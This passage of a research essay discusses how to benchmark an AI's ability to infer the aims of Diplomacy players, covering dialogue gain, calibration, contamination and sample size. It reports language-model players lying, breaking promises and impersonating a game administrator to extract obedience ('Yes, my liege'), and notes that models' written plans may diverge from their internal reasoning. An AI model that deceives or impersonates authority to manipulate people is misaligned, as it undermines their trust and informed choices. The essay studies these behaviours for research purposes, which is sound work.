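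Anyone applying the formula to Diplomacy should also require the action to match the plan. With only two possible actions, an action and a plan that both differ from the announcement must be the same, but a Diplomacy player usually has more options. Germany could plan to attack Norway with a fleet in the Skagerrak, promise to enter Sweden and finally go to Denmark. The printed formula would count this as premeditated, although Shi and colleagues write that they exclude such cases.

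One reason to distrust written plans is that researchers asked for them, and asking may change what the player does. Asking the model playing Germany whether it intends to keep a promise may suggest breaking it. Writing down a plan may also make the model more likely to follow it, as it may for people who type in a plan. The written plan would then predict Germany's order well without showing what Germany would have done if nobody had asked.

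A stated reason is harder to check than a stated move. Suppose Germany writes that it will attack Norway because England is about to betray it. The orders can confirm the attack, but Germany might have attacked anyway. Shi and colleagues caution that a private plan is generated text and may not reflect the computation behind the model's choice. They describe their measure as self-reported premeditation and cite 2025 research showing that models' internal states can diverge from what they write. Their experiments don't measure how often this happens, so a match between plan and action is much weaker evidence about the motive than about the move.

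Even an accurate diary entry may be written too late to show whether a promise was sincere. In one of Duffy and colleagues' games, Kimi-K2, playing France, ordered Italy to pull back its armies in Fall 1906 and offered to move a French army to Tuscany and discuss a demilitarised zone in the Alps. Italy complied. In Spring 1908, France sent the army in Tuscany to attack Rome and wrote in its diary that this would disrupt Italy's southern holdings. The entry gives a motive for the attack but doesn't show whether France was already planning it when it made the offer.

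A player's rating of another power can change for reasons unrelated to trust. In another experiment, Mistral Small played six powers that all considered Turkey an enemy, and another model, playing Turkey, tried to win them over. One method was a fake administrator's message ordering the recipient to obey and reply "Yes, my liege." It improved ratings in 31% of attempts, compared with 11% for lying. Duffy and colleagues recorded the ratings after one negotiation phase but not the orders that followed, so it is unclear whether players who raised their rating of Turkey would have stopped attacking it.

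Replaying a turn would be a stronger test. The harness can run the same phase many times with one thing changed, and Duffy and colleagues ran some experiments with 120 repetitions for less than $10. They compared prompts and ways of persuading, but a researcher could also replace "Norway" with "Denmark" in Germany's stated intent. If the orders change too, the stated intent influences them; if not, Germany's choice depends on something else.

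Researchers could also use replays to estimate how likely each move was, which they can't do from the log of a single human game. If Germany attacks Norway in 84 of 120 replays, its policy gives that attack a probability of about 70%. Researchers would have to exclude technical failures from the count, because the harness orders a unit to hold when a model repeatedly fails to give a valid order in time.

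### From model players to human ones

A system that correctly infers the aims of model players may still misjudge the aims of people. The models all begin with the same written instruction to win 18 centres, so a system could often be right by assuming that every player is following it. People choose some of their own aims. Birsan, for example, occasionally tries to get a unit to Edinburgh.

The players in these experiments are also unusually alike. In Duffy and colleagues' main games, one model played six of the seven powers, and in some of Yao and colleagues' games, a single model controlled two or more rival powers. If the model inferring each power's goals is closely related to the players, it may succeed by predicting what it would have written itself. Li and colleagues compared the negotiation tactics of people and language models, but similar tactics wouldn't show that people and models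 have the same goals.

Shi and colleagues found that some models treat an announcement as a commitment and others treat it as cheap talk. A model that breaks its announcement is also not always being selfish. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama 4 Maverick announced the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one 98.4% of the time, which left the whole group better off. An observer who had learned from GPT-5.2 that broken announcements mean selfishness would have misread the Llama players.

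Models may also respond to defeat in ways that few people would. In one game, o3, playing Russia, demanded Constantinople from Kimi-K2's Turkey in return for a ceasefire. Turkey gave it up although it could have defended itself, and Russia then attacked Ankara. Facing elimination in Fall 1905, Turkey agreed to disband its fleet in Syria and passed Russia information about Italy's plans. A system trained on that game might expect a beaten player to help the winner, but a human player such as Birsan might have spent his last turns on revenge.

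## How to test whether an AI infers the aims of all seven players

A system that learned about negotiation from language-model players might misjudge people. Researchers could check by testing it on human games in which they already know what each player wanted. No published benchmark seems to do this for all seven players of a game with negotiation, although a small or recent one would be easy to miss. Researchers have tried several parts of such a test separately.

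The closest published work is *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*. In one version of its test, a predictor takes the point of view of one player in a recorded human game and predicts the orders of all the other players. The table shows the percentage of orders each predictor got right in games without messages. The last column covers only units whose orders could affect another player's unit.

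| Predictor | All units | Interacting units |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 16.8% | 10.9% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 20.7% | 16.5% |
| Each unit's most frequent order in past games | 22.6% | 16.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on 20,000 examples | 30.7% | 26.6% |
| DipNet, trained to imitate human players | 45.9% | 43.0% |

The GPT-6 models did no better than a lookup table of common orders. They ran at a low reasoning setting, without a map or a list of legal orders, so they can probably do better. The scores pool the units of all the other players, so they don't show whether a predictor understood Germany better than Turkey. They also record only the predictor's best guess, not its confidence.

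Kulkarni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Coalition Structure Detection in Natural Language-based Interactions*, come closer to covering every relationship in the game. Their program takes the position of an outsider who reads all the conversations, and it looks for agreements between any two players. An agreement consists of one unit from each player and the order that each unit should receive, such as an English fleet supporting a German fleet into Sweden. To find agreements, the program compares the moves that Cicero's models expect before and after the talks. It then gives each agreement a weight for each player:

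weight for England = value of the agreement to England × England's belief that Germany will keep it

The final score is England's weight multiplied by Germany's. Kulkarni and colleagues report high scores for agreements that players were likely to honour and low scores for those they were likely to break. But of two agreements that players are equally likely to keep, the more valuable one scores higher. The score is therefore not a probability, and nobody can check it by testing whether agreements scored at 0.6 hold 60% of the time.

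Yao and colleagues' software already prompts models for similar judgments, telling each model player to assess whether the others "might be truthful or deceptive" before it writes its messages. A benchmark would need to save those judgments as probabilities and compare them with what the other players did.

### Five questions about each power

The AI should answer under three conditions. In the first, it sees only the board and all earlier orders. In the second, it also sees the messages that one player sent and received, and in the third, it sees every message. The second condition needs seven runs, one for each player, and in each run the AI infers the aims of the other six.

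| Question about each power | When the AI answers | Record that supplies the answer |
|---|---|---|
| What will it order? | At the deadline | Final orders |
| What does it plan before the talks? | Before the turn's first message | Pre-negotiation plan |
| Will it change that plan? | At the deadline, after seeing the plan | Plan compared with final orders |
| Whom will it attack next? | At the deadline | Orders over the next three movement turns |
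| Who is its ally? | At the deadline | Support between the two players over the same three turns |

Suppose Germany plans to enter the North Sea, promises England it will enter Sweden, and ends up going to Denmark because of France. The correct answers to the first three questions are Denmark, the North Sea and yes. If Germany's first attack in the next three turns is on a French fleet, its next target is France. If Germany and England support each other during those turns, they count as allies. "Nobody" must be a possible answer to the last two questions, since a player may go three turns without attacking or supporting anyone.

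The AI should answer the second question before the talks start, because a message such as "I was going to the North Sea, but you've convinced me" would reveal the plan. It should then see the plan before it answers the third question. Otherwise, a wrong guess about the plan could also make it wrong about the change.

The last two questions come closest to asking about aims, but their correct answers are still based on players' behaviour. Germany may attack France the following year because of something France did after the AI answered. A good score would show that the AI can predict how a player's relationships will develop. That is useful evidence about the player's aims, but it doesn't identify them, since different aims can lead to the same orders.

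No existing dataset has all these answers for seven human players. Wongkamjan and colleagues' 24 games include plans, but Cicero filled most of the seats. Peskov and colleagues' 12 games have lie labels but no plans. A full test would need new games in which seven people enter their orders before each round of talks.

### Measuring what the messages add

The dialogue gain compares the probability that the AI gives to the order a player actually submitted, with and without the messages:

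gain = log₂ P(order | board and messages) − log₂ P(order | board)

The result is in bits. If the AI gives Germany's true order a probability of 0.30 from the board alone and 0.60 from the board and messages, the gain is log₂(0.60 / 0.30) = 1 bit. Each doubling of the probability adds one bit, and each halving subtracts one.

| Probability from the board | Probability with messages | Gain in bits |
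|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.60 | +1.0 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | +1.0 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | −1.6 |

In the second row, the messages moved the AI's prediction in the right direction, but it probably still expects some other order, so a count of correct guesses would show no improvement. The last row shows what happens when the AI believes a lie. One order is weak evidence because a player may choose between two moves almost at random, so researchers should average the gain over many orders.

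They should also check that the AI's probabilities match how often players submit the orders. For example, players should submit about 60% of the orders to which the AI gives a probability of 0.6. An order with a probability of zero would produce an infinite penalty if a player submitted it, so the scoring program should spread a small share of the probability, say 1%, evenly over all the legal orders. Kulkarni and colleagues put the average number of legal orders at 26 per unit, so an order that the AI had ruled out would keep a probability of about 0.0004.

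A positive gain doesn't prove that the AI understood the conversation, so the test needs a control with blanked-out messages, like the one in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*. There, GPT-6-Sol predicted the whole next board correctly 8.9% of the time without messages, 10.2% with blank ones and 11.1% with real ones, so more than half of the improvement didn't depend on the words. The same control can divide a gain in bits. If the AI gives the true order a probability of 0.30 from the board alone, 0.40 with blanked messages and 0.60 with real ones, the pattern of contact adds 0.4 bits and the words add 0.6.

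In that experiment, a small model trained on such games got 47.0% of the other players' orders right without messages and 47.9% with them. But in 44% of the test cases, the model had no messages to read because the player whose messages it was given had sent and received none that turn. If messages helped only in the remaining cases, they improved accuracy there by about 1.6 percentage points. That is still a small improvement, but researchers should report silent turns separately because including them can understate how much messages help.

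The gain also depends on how much the AI infers from the board alone. In games without messages, players infer each other's intentions from moves. Dharna and colleagues describe how Diplodocus, Meta's program for those games, signaled that it wanted to cooperate by making moves with no tactical purpose. An AI that notices such signals might give Germany's order a probability of 0.50 before reading any messages. If the messages then raise it to 0.60, the gain is only 0.3 bits. An AI that went from 0.30 to 0.60 would gain 1 bit, although the first AI understands Germany at least as well. Researchers should therefore publish the board-only score next to the gain.

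### Conventional openings and averages

Many players open in conventional ways, and an AI can predict these openings without understanding anyone. Suppose 90 of 100 players of Turkey make the same first move. An AI that always gives this move a probability of 0.90 will pick the right move 90 times.

Now suppose that a second AI reads the messages and finds hints of something unusual in 20 of the games. It gives the usual move a probability of 0.55 in those games and 0.99 in the other 80. Turkey makes the usual move in 11 of those 20 and 79 of the other 80. The usual move is always the second AI's first choice, so it also picks the right move 90 times and has the same accuracy as the first. But the second AI has an advantage of about 0.19 bits per game, because it gave the usual move a lower probability in the games where Turkey made it less often.

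Researchers should keep all the openings, report the first game year separately, and compare every score with a table of common orders drawn from other games. Testing only the unusual openings would reward an AI for always predicting something strange, because the researchers would have removed every case in which that prediction was wrong.

Averages can hide failures too. An AI that gains 0.5 bits on six powers and loses 1.5 bits on Germany has an average gain of about 0.2, which looks respectable even though the AI badly misjudges Germany. Pooling the units lets large powers dominate the score. If six surviving powers have 10, 8, 6, 5, 3 and 2 units, and an AI predicts 60% of the orders for each of the three largest and 10% for each of the others, its accuracy is 45% over all units but 35% when averaged across the powers. A test of whether an AI understands every player should report each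 power's score, along with an average that counts the powers equally.

### What could make the scores misleading

The AI may have seen the games before. Peskov and colleagues' conversations and labels have been public for years, and so have many games without messages. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* checks for this kind of knowledge, but on its other data source, the betting market Polymarket. Shown only a market's question, event and end date, GPT-6-Luna claimed to know the outcome of 82% of the older markets and was right about 98% of those. GPT-6-Sol claimed to know 68% and was right about 99% of those. Both almost never claimed to know the outcome of newer markets. Their forecasts of prices one hour ahead were no worse on the newer markets, so knowing a market's outcome didn't seem to help with these forecasts.

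A model that remembers a Diplomacy conversation may also remember the orders that followed. To check for this, researchers can show the model part of a game and ask for the next message word for word. A close match would be strong evidence that the model had seen the game, but failing to recite the message wouldn't prove that it hadn't. New games are safer if people play them after the developers finish collecting the model's training data. Duffy and colleagues' software can produce new games cheaply, including each player's stated intentions, but the players would be language models.

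The test also needs enough new games. The number of games matters more than the number of orders, because the hundreds of orders in one game aren't independent. An alliance between France and England, for example, affects the orders of both for years. Suppose that an AI's average gain varies between games with a standard deviation of 0.5 bits. The 95% confidence interval would be about ±0.32 bits with 12 games, ±0.21 with 24 and ±0.10 with 100. Both labelled collections would then be too small to reliably detect a true gain of 0.2 bits. Wongkamjan and colleagues paid each player at least $70. At that minimum, 100 games with seven people each would cost $49,000 in fees.

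People who answer a call for players may take part in several games. If the AI has studied a player's earlier games, it may recognise that person's habits instead of working out what they want now. Recognising habits can be useful, and *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling* (2026) tests this ability by giving a program several bargaining games played by one AI agent and asking it to predict the agent's decisions in new ones. A Diplomacy test should measure the two abilities separately, so no player in the main test games should appear in the training games. Cicero plays in all 24 of Wongkamjan and colleagues' games, so inferences about its aims should be scored separately.

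Including eliminated powers inflates a test's scores, because predicting that a power with no units will give no orders takes no skill. Players also often have nothing to order in the retreat and build phases. In *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, three versions of a small model predicted 29.6% of the other players' orders correctly. They scored 47.5% on a second measure, partly because it marked every case as correct when the other players gave no orders. Researchers should score only powers that have a real choice, and state how many turns each power's average covers.

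A human player sees only six of the game's 21 conversations, so for a fair comparison with the person playing England, the AI should read only England's six. That person should answer the same questions as the AI just before the deadline and be paid for accuracy. The AI shouldn't see England's final orders, because an order supporting Germany into Sweden would reveal that England believes the promise. The human will still have an advantage, because England can question Germany when in doubt, while the AI must rely on the questions England asked.

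Finally, an AI may answer the same request differently each time. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* tested 17 sets of identical requests at the setting meant to remove randomness, and GPT-6-Sol gave consistent predictions in only three. Researchers can repeat each request and average the probabilities.

### Predicting players and playing against them

An AI could predict all seven players well and still be a poor negotiator. According to *Observer, Not Player* (Wang and Liu, 2025), critics distinguish *literal* theory of mind (predicting what others will do) from *functional* theory of mind (adapting to them). The critics want tests in which the AI has to take part.

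Wang and Liu nevertheless defend testing a model by having it watch games, because a player's win rate depends on pattern recognition, planning, understanding of opponents and luck, and can't measure any one of these separately. In their test, a language model watches games of rock-paper-scissors and forecasts the results, and its probabilities are scored with measures related to the one behind dialogue gain. Wang and Liu know the true probabilities of each strategy in their games, but Diplomacy researchers don't have that information about their players.

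A large competition shows how misleading wins can be. *MINDGAMES* (2026) analyses 944 programs that 76 teams entered in contests across four games. In Secret Mafia, a six-player game of hidden roles, some programs made so many invalid moves that an opponent could rise in the rankings by avoiding errors. It is similarly unclear what Cicero's league wins measure.

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) contains the best recent evidence for the critics. It presents the same problems as both questions and tasks. In the question version, a model reads a story and answers questions about what each character believes. In the task version, it has to create those beliefs by moving people and objects between rooms. The table covers 440 problems that involve false beliefs, with percentages calculated from the published counts.

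| Model | Passed the question | Passed the task | Passed the task after passing the question | Passed the task after failing the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% | 36% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% | 38% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% | 52% | 31% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% | 82% | 73% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro usually gave correct answers about who believed what, but it seldom managed to bring those beliefs about. GPT-5 did about equally well on the questions and the tasks, and it often passed a task after failing the matching question. A test made up only of questions would have ranked GPT-5 last of the four models, although it was by far the best at the tasks.

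The characters in these tasks go wherever the model sends them, while Diplomacy players are much less likely to do what they're asked. Slater and colleagues also caution that their results don't cover intentions or desires. But if the gap is this wide for simple beliefs about who is in which room, we can't assume that an AI's observer score shows how well it would negotiate.

In *Belief Without Behavior*, Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf (2026) found a similar weakness in 11 small models that process both images and text. One agent knew which of two boxes held a reward and had to guide or mislead another through speech, movement, gaze and facial expression. Most models gave incoherent signals, and their partners often failed to act on the signals they did receive. Telling a model to reason about the other agent's beliefs made no reliable difference. The study measured only behaviour, so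 it can't show whether a model failed to understand its partner or understood but failed to act on that understanding.

In Diplomacy itself, poor prediction seems to be what limits AI players so far. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* tested a program that chose among up to ten sets of orders by using a language model to predict the board after each. This method gained the program extra supply centres when the model was told what the other players would do, but almost none when it had to guess. In a related experiment, an agent succeeded if it had at least as many centres after ten phases as at the start. Plans made in one small model's simulation of the game succeeded 83% of the time there, but only 41% of the time when the researchers replayed them under the real rules. An agent that planned on the real board succeeded 65% of the time.

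These experiments show that bad predictions lead to bad plans. But a simple formula picked the orders by counting centres and surviving units, so the experiments don't show whether a language model would use good predictions.

A combined test could examine both steps by having the AI play one seat, state its predictions for the other six powers, and then write its own orders. In the Fall 1908 example, a Germany that cares only about its score should go to Sweden unless it thinks a French attack on Denmark is more than about 82% likely. If an AI playing Germany put the chance at 95% and still went to Sweden, it would have failed to use its own prediction. If it put the chance at 20% and France attacked, the error would be in the prediction. Since asking for predictions may change how the AI plays, it should also play some games without being asked for them.

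The observer test is the better way to find out whether an AI can infer what players want, because it measures this directly and covers all seven players at once. The combined test matters more to anyone who plans to let the AI negotiate.

### From Diplomacy to a shared conversation

Passing the observer test wouldn't show that an AI can follow a meeting of seven people. In a meeting everyone hears everything, so a speaker has to choose words that suit six listeners at once. An AI that learned to compare private conversations would lose its best evidence of double-dealing. It would also need skills that the logs don't test, such as noticing who stays silent after a proposal or whom a remark is meant for.

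Outside the game, a lie can damage a reputation or a career, so people in meetings have more reason to stay vague or leave things out. An AI trained on Diplomacy might be too suspicious of sincere promises and might miss evasions because it had learned to look for false statements about moves. Its probabilities would need to be checked again on meetings, even if it still ranked the speakers correctly.

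Diplomacy players also compete for a fixed number of centres, while colleagues planning a project may all gain from the same decision. An AI that has seen only contests for territory could misread a request for help as an attempt to gain an advantage. Kulkarni and colleagues mention a variant in which all players can do well together, and language models playing it reached good results for the whole group. Testing the same AI on both versions would show how much it relies on assuming conflict.

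Diplomacy players are also an unusual group. Researchers have recruited them from hobby forums and websites, where people share abbreviations, standard openings and ideas about what counts as a betrayal. Slater and colleagues' results suggest that a change of setting can affect a model's performance even when the underlying problem stays the same. They set the same problems in a hospital, a hotel, a military base, a government building and a wedding reception. GPT-5's pass rate varied between these settings with a standard deviation of about five percentage points, compared with about one point for people.

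Still, Diplomacy has an advantage that ordinary conversation rarely offers, because every round of talk ends in orders that a computer can compare with the players' words. After a meeting, there may be no record of what anybody did about it, and participants who are asked what they wanted may tidy up their accounts. Meetings that end in a recorded choice, such as a secret ballot, a bid or a signed contract, would be the best places to test an AI that had done well on Diplomacy, because researchers could calculate the dialogue gain in the same way.

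Researchers could also move towards such meetings in steps. Duffy and colleagues' software already lets players write to everyone at once, so seven people could play one set of games with private messages and another with only public ones, under the same rules for orders. If the AI's gain disappeared in the public games, the AI would probably do poorly in a meeting too. If the gain remained, researchers could next try a game without territory, and then a group of people who had never played Diplomacy.
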